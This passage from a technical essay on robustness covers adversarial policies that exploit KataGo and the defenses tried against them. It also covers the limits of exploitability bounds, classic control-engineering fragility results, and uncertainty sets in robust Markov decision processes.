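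Capturing a surrounded group is a basic rule of Go, so this "cyclic" attack is clearly inside the modeled game and does not depend on any dispute about scoring. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. Against the original program with 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is stronger than any human, it won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, where KataGo needs more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games. Training the adversary used about 14 percent of KataGo's computing budget.

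The adversary loses to human amateurs and beats KataGo only by exploiting a particular blind spot, which people can exploit too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the recorded games and then won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. KataGo had been in wide use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

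### Three defenses

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, KataGo beat the original adversary in 94.1 percent of games even without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that accompanies the research. The researchers then trained the adversary further against this version. The retrained adversary moved the ring of stones from the corner of the board to the middle of one side and won 47 percent of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

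*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defense and two others on later versions of KataGo. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won.

| Defense | Attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
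| Training on attack positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could recapture, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position. An adversary group that had been as good as dead then survives. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network's inputs include the moves that the rule forbids. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more deeply.

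For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo with some search almost always beat every adversary it had trained against. The ninth adversary, which it had not trained against, won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits. They then trained a separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. This adversary used less than 5 percent of the defended program's total training compute and won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, which is enough search for superhuman play. At 4,096 visits it won only 4 percent. The defense made attacks much harder against deep search, where the original adversary had quickly learned to win.

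Every adversary in the nine rounds used a ring, but the rings differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside. A human player can defend against any of these variants with about the same effort. KataGo learned each variant it encountered but not the general idea.

The third defense replaced the convolutional network, a suspected cause of the vulnerability. Most or all of the Go programs known to be vulnerable use convolutional networks, which process the board in small neighborhoods and so have difficulty recognizing a large ring. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached top-human level with enough search. The original adversary, which had never played against it, still won 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits, and a version trained further against it won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. Convolution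 therefore can't be the whole explanation. The researchers now suspect self-play, because training a program only against opponents like itself does little to make it explore strange positions.

The type of network may still matter somewhat. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated convolutional and transformer layers and trained the network on a million games between strong human players. On 24 games from Wang's group, what they call the attack probability was 24 percent, compared with 70 percent for a purely convolutional network. The test used an attack that already existed, and KataGo's own defenses had also looked good on such tests until someone trained a new adversary.

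### What a failed attack shows

Exploitability is measured against the best possible opponent, so the result of any particular opponent gives only a lower bound. If both sides play black and white equally often, an equilibrium player wins at least half of its games against anyone, so an adversary that wins 97 percent shows that its victim's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points, out of a maximum of 50. An adversary that loses every game gives no useful bound, because every strategy has an exploitability of at least zero.

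The patched KataGo shows how uninformative this second bound can be. One adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the program, and another won all 1,048. An evaluator who tested only the first adversary would have seen a perfect defensive record, even though the program, at least without search, was about as exploitable as a Go program can be.

Learned attackers also miss weaknesses in simpler cases. Timbers and colleagues tested one on crude poker strategies whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. Against a player who always calls, the learned attacker found 69 percent of the possible winnings, while an older method built on poker knowledge found 99 percent. Against a player who acts at random, the learned attacker found 99 percent and the older method found 65 percent.

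In chess, the attacker trained by Timbers and colleagues learned to beat an early version of the program but none of the later ones they tried. The program was not especially strong, since it could not beat the engine Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues believe the attacker failed because it never won a game by chance at the start and so had nothing to learn from. A program that is good enough to beat every beginner can therefore stop such an attack and still be far from unexploitable.

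Something similar happened during the nine rounds of attack and defense. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the versions of KataGo they were meant to beat, which made those versions look more robust than the others. The ninth adversary trained for longer and beat all of those versions, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

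If an attack method usually succeeds against comparable programs, its failure suggests that finding a weakness will take more computing power or a better idea. Timbers and colleagues argue that the difficulty of learning an exploit provides information that exploitability alone does not. A strong chess program with one fatal weakness and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable, but only the second is easy to beat. Tseng and colleagues likewise count it as a kind of robustness when an attack takes a lot of resources. Such a claim depends on the attack methods available at the time, whereas a minimax guarantee holds against every member of the set, including those nobody has thought to try.

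Certifying low exploitability requires computing a best response or proving an upper bound on what any opponent can win. Timbers and colleagues could compute an exact best response for Leduc poker, a toy version of poker, in 30 microseconds, while their learned attacker took 150 seconds to approximate one. Nobody can do the exact calculation for KataGo, because Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions.

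## Perturbations of a kind the model leaves out: three results from control engineering

Nobody can solve Go exactly, so a Go program can have weaknesses that its developers never find. Control engineers often work with models of two or three equations, which they can solve exactly. Some of these solutions also failed, because the real system differed from the model in a way the model could not express. Such a perturbation is more like the workshop robot's dead battery than a higher slip probability.

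### Feedback, stability and gain margin

A feedback controller measures the output of a system, which engineers call the plant, and uses the measurement to correct it. Suppose x is a plant's deviation from its target and x′ is the rate at which x changes. Without control, x′ = x, so any deviation grows exponentially. A controller that applies the correction u = −2x changes this to

x′ = x + u = −x,

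and deviations die out. The loop of plant and controller is then stable.

If the motor that applies the correction delivers m times the commanded force, the equation becomes x′ = (1 − 2m)x, which is stable for every m above 0.5. The gain margin is the range of m around 1 in which the loop remains stable. This range has no upper limit here, but it does in most real loops because sensors and motors take time to respond. A strong correction that arrives late pushes the plant past its target, as when someone turns a shower tap too far because the hot water is slow to arrive.

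A margin covers only the errors that the engineer varied when calculating it. A NASA course uses a plant with two motors in which the second also strongly affects the first output. With the course's controller, the loop stays stable for any positive gain of the first motor. But if a fifth of the first motor's command also leaks into the second motor with the opposite sign, the loop is no longer stable. Varying one motor's gain at a time would not reveal this problem.

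### Random noise and a gain error

Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control assumes a linear plant, a cost that grows with the square of the deviations and of the control effort, and Gaussian noise in the plant and the measurements. In the controller, a Kalman filter estimates the plant's state from the measurements, and a regulator multiplies the estimates by fixed numbers to get the correction. If the model is right, no other controller has a lower average cost.

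A controller that can measure every state variable exactly needs no filter, and the optimal regulator then remains stable if the gain falls to just above half its nominal value or rises without limit. It was unknown whether any such guarantee holds with the filter until *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that none does.

The counterexample has two state variables, and the controller measures only the first:

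x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w
x₂′ = x₂ + u + w
y = x₁ + v

Here u is the correction, y is the measurement, and w and v are random noise with intensities σ and 1. The cost is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal regulator sets u to −f times the sum of the estimates of x₁ and x₂, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter adjusts both estimates by d times the difference between the measured and predicted y, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

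Now suppose the motor delivers mu, while the filter still assumes u. One condition for stability is then

1 + (1 − m)df > 0, or m < 1 + 1/(df).

For q = σ = 60, both d and f equal 10, so a gain increase of 1 percent destabilizes the system. The full calculation shows that the system is stable for m between about 0.93 and 1.01. For q = σ = 10,000, the largest tolerable increase is about 0.01 percent, and larger values of q and σ make it arbitrarily small. With exact measurements of both variables and f = 10, the same plant is stable for every m above 0.2.

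The modeled uncertainty was random noise, which could be of any size but did not depend on what the controller did. A gain error adds a small extra input proportional to the controller's command. The filter predicts the effect of each command from the nominal gain, so its estimates are wrong by an amount that depends on the command. The next command depends on those estimates, so a tiny error can grow as it feeds back through the loop.

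LQG minimizes an average rather than a worst case, but its guarantee also covers only what its model includes. Assuming more noise of the same kind does not make the design more robust. In Doyle's counterexample, a larger σ shrinks the margin, although he remarks that engineers often increased σ to make designs less sensitive.

Assuming another kind of noise does help. Doyle suggests adding fictitious noise when designing the filter, an idea engineers developed into a method called loop transfer recovery. If the designer assumes noise of intensity 60 only in the second equation, where the motor acts, the new filter is no longer optimal for the real noise, but the loop tolerates a gain increase of almost 13 percent instead of 1. With an assumed intensity of 10,000, it tolerates an increase of about 60 percent.

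The problem also occurs in discrete time. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) gives a version of Doyle's example that tolerates a gain decrease of 2 percent and an increase of only 0.07 percent. Learning the controller from data doesn't remove the problem. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower limit on the extra cost of any algorithm that learns such a controller from a fixed data set. The limit is high when the best controller depends strongly on details of the plant that are hard to estimate from the data, and the paper's examples include a variant of Doyle's. The paper also notes that some plants lack robustness under any controller, so the design method is not always the cause.

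### Adaptive controllers and fast dynamics

An adaptive controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs, so the designer does not need to know the plant's exact parameter values. By 1980, several researchers had proved that such controllers remain stable. The proofs assume that the designer knows the plant's relative degree, which is the order of the lowest derivative of the output that the input affects directly. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) tested what happens when this assumption is wrong.

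The designer's model of their plant was y′ = −y + 2u, which engineers write as 2/(s + 1), with s standing for differentiation. The real plant multiplied this by

229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The extra factor does not change the steady output, and its transients die out about 15 times as fast as those of the modeled part, so it would be hard to notice in a slow experiment. But it raises the relative degree from 1 to 3.

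The controller computes u = ar − by, where r is the commanded output, y is the measured output, and a and b are the adjustable parameters. The error e is y minus the output of a reference model, 3/(s + 3). The controller changes a at the rate −er and b at the rate ey. For the plant in the designer's model, the ideal values are a = 1.5 and b = 1. The simulations started at a = 1.14 and b = 0.65, and the real plant is also stable if the parameters stay fixed at those values.

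| Command r | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Parameters drift, then unstable |
| 0 | Constant, 3 | Parameters drift, then unstable |

The drift in the fourth row follows from the adjustment rule. The disturbance adds the same wave to the measured output y and the error e. Multiplying a wave by itself gives a positive average, so b rises slightly with every cycle, and a rises with it to keep the average output at 2. Meanwhile, the output looks as if it has settled.

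In the designer's model this would do no harm, since the loop is stable for every positive b. With the fast dynamics included, the loop becomes unstable when b exceeds about 17. A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. The time until instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance amplitude that remains in the output, so halving that amplitude quadruples the time.

At 16.1 radians per second, the frequency in the first and third rows, the system fails faster. The fast dynamics delay the response by half a cycle, so each correction adds to the error. The adaptation strengthens the correction, and the oscillation grows. In the first simulation, the system became unstable while a and b still had values that would have been safe if fixed.

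Rohrs and his colleagues first presented the work at a conference in 1982, and it caused a long dispute. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) corrected errors in the first simulations and concluded that existing adaptive algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. In the 1985 version of the paper, they accepted these algorithms where a stable backup controller or another safety net is available.

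In a commentary published with the 1985 paper, Karl Johan Åström, a leading researcher in adaptive control, wrote that he thought the paper's explanation was incomplete. A constant command provides enough information to determine only one parameter, and this controller adjusts two. In the example, every pair with a = b + 0.5 gives the correct steady output. The parameters can therefore move along this line without causing an error that would bring them back, and even a small disturbance moves them.

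A sine-wave command determines both parameters. According to Åström, the fast dynamics then cause no trouble if the wave is slow enough and is also strong enough to outweigh noise and fast inputs. An engineer who cannot choose the command can monitor whether it carries enough information. If it does not, the controller can add a test signal or stop adapting. Rohrs and colleagues agree that such signals help, but warn that the system may still tolerate only an extremely small modeling error. They also report that filtering the output or the error does not eliminate the instability.

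Later adaptive controllers commonly stop adapting when the error is below a threshold, limit the parameters to a fixed range, or pull them slowly back toward chosen values. These changes prevent unlimited drift, but the designer has to choose the threshold or range. A threshold below the real disturbance still lets the parameters drift, and a range for b that extends to 30 would still allow this plant to become unstable.

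### Robust controllers and errors in their own coefficients

H-infinity control, which George Zames introduced around 1980, includes errors in the plant explicitly. It treats the design as a game in which the engineer chooses a controller and nature chooses the worst disturbance. Kwakernaak (1993), in *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization*, derives the method from two functions of frequency. If P is the plant's response and C the controller's, then

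S = 1/(1 + PC) and T = PC/(1 + PC).

S is the sensitivity function, the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of a given frequency. The worst disturbance is a sine wave at the frequency where |S| is largest. T determines how much error in the plant P the loop can have without becoming unstable. If the relative error in P is at most W at each frequency, the loop is stable for every such error exactly when W|T| is below 1 at every frequency. A design that keeps |T| below 5 therefore stays stable under any gain error of up to 20 percent (a relative error of 0.2), including an error of the kind in Doyle's example.

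The test assumes that the error does not change the number of unstable motions in the plant. It can also be too cautious, because covering changes in a single parameter may require a large W, which admits many errors that will never occur. Optimizing only for stability can give a useless controller. If the plant is stable and every error leaves it stable, switching the controller off makes T zero, the best possible value, but leaves every disturbance uncorrected.

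The test covers errors in the plant, but the controller itself also has coefficients, which a circuit or computer reproduces only approximately. Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, showed by examples that several optimal and robust design methods, including H-infinity, can produce controllers that fail under tiny errors in these coefficients. Their first example controls the plant

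(s − 1)/(s² − s − 2).

The controller was designed to tolerate the largest possible increase in gain, and it remains stable up to 3.5 times the nominal gain. But it becomes unstable if the gain falls by only 0.08 percent. By Keel and Bhattacharyya's measure, it tolerates errors of about 0.00002 percent in its coefficients.

*Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Mäkilä, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998) contains four objections from Mäkilä. He argues that the problem was already well known, that the examples were poorly chosen, and that changing either the optimization criterion or the way the controller is implemented would fix the problem. Keel and Bhattacharyya rejected all four.

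Moreira and Basilio (2007), in *Fragility problem revisited*, later recalculated the examples. The original measure treats the coefficients as a single vector and divides the size of the smallest destabilizing change by the length of that vector. In a magnetic suspension example, the largest coefficient is almost 10¹⁸, and the nearest unstable controller differs mainly in one coefficient, which falls by 80 percent from about 1,468. Dividing that change by the length of the vector gives a tolerance of about 10⁻¹³ percent. If every coefficient may instead be wrong by up to the same percentage of its own value, the controller tolerates 6.58 percent.

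This correction makes less difference in the first example, where it raises the tolerance to 0.0377 percent. Moreira and Basilio attribute the remaining fragility to the design goal and redesign the controller to tolerate changes in both directions. The table also includes an arbitrary controller that Keel and Bhattacharyya used for comparison.

| Controller | Stable range of gain | Tolerated error in every coefficient |
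|---|---|---|
| Optimized for gain increases | 0.9992 to 3.5 | 0.0377% |
| Arbitrary | 0.794 to 1.252 | 11.17% |
| Redesigned | 0.751 to 1.498 | 14.2% |

The plant is difficult to control because, for any linear controller with fixed coefficients, the highest tolerable gain is less than four times the lowest. The first controller comes close to this limit, but its stable range lies almost entirely above the nominal gain. Its uncertainty set contained only gain increases, so the nominal model was at the edge of the set and even a slight decrease fell outside it. An error that lowers every coefficient in the controller's numerator by 0.1 percent has the same effect as a 0.1 percent decrease in gain.

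The recalculations support Mäkilä on the choice of examples and the value of a better criterion. They give no reason to think that H-infinity controllers are fragile in general. Keel and Bhattacharyya were still right that a design can be optimal for the errors it models and fail when the controller's coefficients are slightly off. Designers can include those errors in the uncertainty set. *Robust, non-fragile and optimal controller design via linear matrix inequalities* (Abdallah, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 1998) presents a method that allows for errors in both the plant and the controller's gains.

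### Whether robustness inside a set has a cost outside it

The three results might suggest that every gain in robustness against modeled errors costs robustness against others. For one class of systems there is a theorem of this kind, due to Hendrik Bode in the 1940s. It applies to a stable feedback loop with one input and one output whose plant and controller are linear and do not change over time. The combined response PC must also fall at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies ω. Then

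∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the unstable poles of PC).

The unstable poles are the growth rates of the motions that would grow without feedback. If there are none, the integral is zero. Feedback reduces disturbances at frequencies where |S| is below 1 and amplifies them where |S| is above 1, so reducing them at some frequencies requires amplifying them at others. Unstable poles make the integral positive, which requires still more amplification.

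Suppose a controller for a stable plant reduces disturbances to a tenth at all frequencies up to 10 radians per second. This contributes 10 × ln 0.1, or about −23, to the integral. If all the amplification has to fit between 10 and 20, the geometric mean of |S| there must be about 10. If it can spread evenly from 10 to 110, a factor of about 1.26 is enough. Amplification by 1.26 may be harmless, especially if few disturbances have those frequencies. With a factor of 10, however, a modeling error in PC of only a tenth of the nominal gain can make the loop unstable.

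Bode's conditions also explain why Doyle's plant had such good margins with exact measurements. In that loop, PC falls only as fast as 1/ω, so the theorem does not apply, and |S| never exceeds 1. Real sensors and motors respond with some delay, which makes PC fall faster at high frequencies and restores the tradeoff. Doyle later wrote in *Robust and optimal control* (1996), a history of the field, that the margins for exact measurements had "no practical value".

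The theorem is about disturbances of different frequencies, not the boundary of an uncertainty set. An engineer can put the amplification at frequencies where the plant is well known and disturbances are rare. A neural network policy is usually nonlinear, so its response to a wave can depend on the wave's size and other conditions. In that case, no single function S describes the response, and Bode's formula does not apply.

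Carlson and Doyle (1999), in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, propose a broader pattern based on a simulated forest. Each square of a 32 by 32 grid either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on a random square, more often in some parts of the grid than in others, and burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The designer knows these probabilities and arranges the trees to maximize the average number that survive. One of their methods adds trees one at a time, each where it helps most. In the best layouts this method finds, more than 90 percent of squares still hold a tree after an average fire.

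The forest layouts have many firebreaks where sparks are likely and large unbroken stands where sparks are rare. If sparks start landing evenly across the grid, large fires become more common than small ones. A single tree in a firebreak also lets a fire through. Carlson and Doyle use the term "highly optimized tolerance" for this combination of high performance under expected conditions and great sensitivity to other conditions.

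Suppose a row of 100 trees has one firebreak, and 90 percent of sparks land among the first 20 trees. The best place for the break is right after those 20, where the average fire burns 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 26 trees. If sparks become equally likely everywhere, the average loss with this layout rises to 68 trees. A break in the middle is the minimax choice, with a loss of 50 trees wherever the spark lands. The optimized layout is fragile because its designer relied on the spark probabilities, but it still does better under the new conditions than a row with no break, which always loses all 100 trees. The minimax calculation does not cover a tree growing in the gap, which would connect the two sections in either layout.

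Carlson and Doyle do not claim that the tradeoff is unavoidable in every system. They describe the forest as a simple model of no specific system, and say that a designer can protect against flaws or multiple sparks by accepting a lower yield. They point to similar patterns in computer networks, power grids and living organisms, but as comparisons, not derivations. *Re-inventing Willis*, a later critical review, disputes another part of the theory, its explanation of why fire sizes follow a power law. In the version it examines, that result depends on other power laws that Carlson and Doyle assumed.

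In experiments, training a learned policy against one kind of disturbance has sometimes improved and sometimes reduced its robustness to other kinds. Vinitsky and colleagues trained the simulated robot Hopper against adversaries that could disturb only its joint commands. Training against three adversaries also helped the robot cope with changed mass and friction, while training against a single adversary made it slightly worse at this.

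## Uncertainty sets chosen so that the problem can be solved

Engineers accept the excess conservatism of Kwakernaak's stability test because the test is easy to compute. Designers of robust MDPs usually make a similar compromise by choosing an uncertainty set whose worst case they can compute one state at a time. Such a set often includes environments that nobody considers plausible, and it can still omit quite likely ones.

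### Why the general problem is hard

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, credit Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) with proving that computing a fixed policy's robust value over a set U is NP-hard in general, as is finding the best policy. For an NP-hard problem, the running time of every known exact method can grow extremely fast as the problem gets larger, and most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. The result holds even if U is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members.

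Grand-Clément gives a short proof, adapted from Goh and colleagues. A traveler moves between n towns along one-way roads, starting in his home town and earning 1 each time he is there. The adversary chooses the probability of each road, but the probabilities of the roads into each town must add up to 1, as must those of the roads out of it. Under this condition, the traveler takes at most n steps on average to return home. The adversary's best choice is therefore a tour that visits every town once before returning home, which gives the traveler a return of 1/(1 − γⁿ), or about 2.44 for five towns and γ = 0.9. If the roads allow no such tour, his return is higher whatever the adversary does. Computing the worst case therefore shows whether a tour exists, which is a classic NP-hard problem.

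The condition on incoming roads makes this hard because the adversary's choice in one town limits its choices in all the others. Without the condition, the adversary would only need to find a loop that the traveler can reach from home and that never leads back there, and a computer can look for such a loop very quickly. The traveler would then earn 1 at the start and nothing afterwards.

### Rectangular sets

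Rectangularity removes such links between states. In a rectangular set, the adversary's choice in one state never limits its choice in another. The name comes from the shape of the set. Suppose a robot crosses two floors, each with a slip probability between 0 and 0.2. If the two probabilities can vary separately, the possible pairs fill a square. If they are always equal because the same cleaner waxes both floors, the pairs lie on its diagonal. The smallest rectangular set that contains the diagonal is the whole square.

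Rectangular uncertainty sets come in two common versions. An (s,a)-rectangular set has a separate set U(s,a) of next-state distributions for each state-action pair. An s-rectangular set has a separate set for each state, which may link the distributions for different actions in that state. Nilim and El Ghaoui, and also Iyengar, worked with the first version. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem named the second.

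For an (s,a)-rectangular set, the highest robust value v(s) from each state satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over a of min over p in U(s,a) of [ r(s,a) + γ p·v ].

Here r(s,a) is the immediate reward and p·v is the average of v over the next states, weighted by their probabilities p. To solve the equation, a program starts with any guess for v, computes the right-hand side for every state, and uses the results as its next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, less than 0.003 percent of the initial error remains after 100 rounds.

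The equation finds a worst distribution p separately for each state and action. For v to be a policy's actual value under some model in U, these distributions must together form a single model in U. They always do when U is rectangular, because the choice of distribution in one state doesn't restrict the choice in another. An ordinary MDP is easy to solve for the same reason, since a policy can combine any action in one state with any action in another. Grand-Clément points out that finding the worst case for a fixed policy over a rectangular set is itself an ordinary MDP, with the adversary as the decision-maker.

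Here, "independently" means that the adversary can choose each value separately, not that the estimation errors are statistically independent. Suppose a designer has separate data on ten slip probabilities, and each has a 2.5 percent chance of lying above the upper end of its interval. The rectangular worst case puts all ten at their upper ends, even though the chance that all ten lie above them is about 10⁻¹⁶ if the errors are statistically independent.

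The machine with two buttons, one for a rewarding room and one for an empty room, shows the difference between the two versions. An s-rectangular set can consist of the two possible wirings and their mixtures, and pressing at random then guarantees about 2.4 with γ = 0.9. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, each button's destination varies independently, so the set must also include a machine on which both buttons lead to the empty room, and the guarantee drops to 0.

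Even the s-rectangular calculation understates what a player can guarantee when the set contains only the two fixed wirings. A player with memory can then guarantee 4.3, but the step-by-step method still gives 2.4, as if the set included the mixtures. In one mixture, each button leads to the rewarding room half the time, so memory does not help.

The s-rectangular version also has a practical drawback, because its best policy may have to randomize, whereas an (s,a)-rectangular set always has a best policy that picks one action per state. Grand-Clément notes that it may be hard to explain to practitioners why a random number should decide a patient's treatment.

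### Ten corridors

A robot has to cross ten corridors in a row. Exactly one is icy, nobody knows which, and the robot has a 0.2 probability of slipping there, which would end the trip. The robot gets through with probability 0.80 whichever corridor is icy, so its worst-case success probability over the ten models is also 0.80. These models do not form a rectangular set, because ice in one corridor rules out ice in the others.

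To use the robust Bellman equation, the designer has to let each corridor be icy or dry separately. If success earns 1 and we omit discounting because the trip is short, then working backward gives a value of 0.8 at the entrance to the tenth corridor, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 at the ninth, and 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, at the first. Each step compares ice with no ice in one corridor, without accounting for whether another corridor already has the ice.

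The larger set has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 models, and the program finds the worst of them with ten comparisons. With a hundred corridors, it would need a hundred comparisons to find the worst of about 10³⁰ models.

The guarantee of 0.11 is valid, since the larger set contains all ten real possibilities. The guarantee also holds in cases the designer never meant to include, such as three frozen corridors, where the robot succeeds with probability 0.51. But a loose guarantee can lead to a bad decision. Suppose a route around the building succeeds half the time. Under the rectangular set, the robot goes outside because 0.50 is higher than 0.11, although its probability of success through the corridors would have been 0.80 in every real case.

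Shrinking the set can produce the right guarantee for one task and a wrong one for another. Suppose a designer finds 0.11 absurd and limits the slip probability in each corridor to at most 2.2 percent. The rectangular guarantee for the whole trip rises to 0.80, which happens to be correct, but the new set contains none of the ten real models, because each of them has a corridor with a slip probability of 20 percent. If the robot later has to cross only one corridor, the calculated guarantee is 0.978, but the robot succeeds with probability 0.80 if that corridor is the icy one.

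It is hard to say how often designers shrink their sets for this reason. Petrik and Russell did something close to this when they ruled out next states missing from the data. Panaganti and Kalathil, who judged each radius by test results, found instead that a fairly large one worked best on FrozenLake. Designers who judge a set by how high its guarantee is are more tempted to shrink it.

A better repair adds to the state a record of whether the robot has already met the ice. Each corridor then has two versions, and the adversary can put ice only in the version where none has appeared yet. The enlarged problem is rectangular again, and solving it gives a guarantee of 0.80. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) used this kind of limit in their "lightning does not strike twice" sets, which let the system deviate from the nominal model only a limited number of times. With a limit of three, each corridor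 needs four versions and the guarantee is 0.51. Grand-Clément lists these sets among the non-rectangular ones that remain manageable under additional assumptions.

The repair takes little extra computation here because the robot passes each corridor only once. If the robot could return to a corridor, the state would also have to record which visited corridors were icy, or else the adversary could move the ice between visits. The number of possible records grows exponentially with the number of corridors.

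### Next states that a set leaves out

The rectangular set for the corridors is too large. Other common sets are too small in a way that depends on how they measure the distance from the nominal model. Many designers use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a distribution p and a nominal distribution p̂ is

KL(p, p̂) = Σ p(s′) ln( p(s′) / p̂(s′) ).

The uncertainty set is then a ball containing all distributions whose divergence from p̂ is at most some radius. When the only uncertainty is whether an event happens, the table gives the smallest radius at which the ball includes a distribution that puts the event's probability at 20 percent.

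| Nominal probability | Radius needed to allow 20 percent |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 0.001 | 0.88 |
| 0.000001 | 2.26 |
| 0 | No radius is enough |

If the nominal probability of an event is zero, the divergence is infinite for every p that makes the event possible, so enlarging the ball does not help. A designer can avoid this problem by giving every transition a tiny nominal probability. With a nominal probability of one in a million, a ball of radius 0.14 already allows the event to happen about 1.6 percent of the time.

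The order of the two distributions in the formula also matters. If p and p̂ are swapped, a ball of radius 0.14 allows an event of nominal probability zero to happen up to 13 percent of the time.

Total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance, does not by itself cause this problem. A ball of radius 0.15 lets any next state gain up to 15 percentage points, including those with a nominal probability of zero. But some designers, including Petrik and Russell, restrict the ball to next states with positive nominal probability, and this support-preserving ball excludes the same next states as the KL ball.

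A Wasserstein ball takes into account both how much probability moves and how far it moves. Suppose the nominal model predicts that a robot will stop at either the 4-meter or the 5-meter mark. A ball with a radius of 0.1 meters allows 10 percent of the probability to move from the 5-meter to the 6-meter mark, even though the nominal model never puts the robot there, or 1 percent to move by 10 meters. This suits a robot whose wheels sometimes roll too far better than one that may take the wrong elevator, because a wrong elevator carries the robot a long way and a small radius allows very little probability to move that far.

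Wasserstein balls can also surround a collection of whole models, such as ten estimates of the slip probabilities from ten different days. In the simplest version, a radius of 0.01 lets the adversary change every day's model by 0.01 or a single day's model by 0.10. Grand-Clément shows that if the adversary chooses separately for each state, this problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP with an s-rectangular set.

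All of these balls keep the nominal model's list of states, which can leave out delays. Suppose a robot carries out every command one step late. When told to stop, it moves for one more step, but in the nominal model it always stops immediately, so no KL ball around that model contains this behavior. A total variation ball contains it only with a radius of 1, which allows any next state with any probability. Adding the previous command to the state makes the delay part of the nominal model, so covering it no longer requires a large radius.

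Some hidden variables do not invalidate the robust guarantee. Suppose the slip probability depends on a temperature that the robot cannot measure and that stays low for hours. An MDP requires the current state to determine the next-state probabilities, and here the robot's state no longer does. But if the slip probability stays inside its interval at every temperature, the robust value from the Bellman equation is still a lower bound, because the real next-state distribution at each step is in U(s,a) and the equation already uses the worst distribution in that set. The guarantee does not cover a hidden variable, such as a failing battery, that leads to a state outside the model.

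### Sets that link states

Goyal and Grand-Clement looked for uncertainty sets that keep some of the links between states while leaving the problem solvable. They write each next-state distribution as a weighted average of a few basic distributions, called factors. The weights are known, and the adversary chooses each factor from its own set. In their motivating medical example, the same genetic or demographic factors influence a patient's progress in every state of health, so the transitions out of different states should change together. They give an efficient algorithm for these sets and prove that at least one optimal policy picks a single action in each state.

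They compared factor sets with s-rectangular ones on two small problems. The first is deciding when to repair a machine that wears out, with ten states and two actions. The second is choosing a low, medium or high dose of a drug for a patient, with five states of health and a sixth for death. Higher doses earn less reward because they are more invasive. Both kinds of set limit the change in any single probability to at most τ, and also limit the total change. The table shows the results for τ = 0.09, scaled so that the best policy for the nominal model earns 100 in that model.

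| Result | Machine, factor set | Machine, s-rectangular | Patient, factor set | Patient, s-rectangular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal policy, worst case | 90.04 | 85.46 | 35.63 | 31.51 |
| Robust policy, worst case | 90.04 | 86.62 | 36.56 | 38.69 |
| Robust policy, nominal model | 100.00 | 97.81 | 92.92 | 89.56 |
| Robust policy, average over random models | 97.55 | 95.79 | 73.77 | 64.94 |

For the last row, Goyal and Grand-Clement drew 10,000 models at random, changing each probability by at most 0.09. The policies from the factor sets did better both on average and under the nominal model. The researchers conclude that factor sets are less conservative.

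In the machine problem, the robust policy for the factor set was identical to the nominal policy, so the better average there came from a policy that did not account for uncertainty. The worst cases in the second row are each taken over a different set, and neither set contains the other, so the figures 36.56 and 38.69 do not show which policy is safer for the patient. Averages over random models are also weak evidence about the worst case.

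A later result in Grand-Clément's lecture notes also changes the explanation for the milder worst cases. When the reward depends only on the current state and action, a policy that depends only on the current state has the same worst case over a factor set as over the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains it. Both problems meet this condition, so the milder worst cases must come from the size and shape of the sets, not from the links between states.

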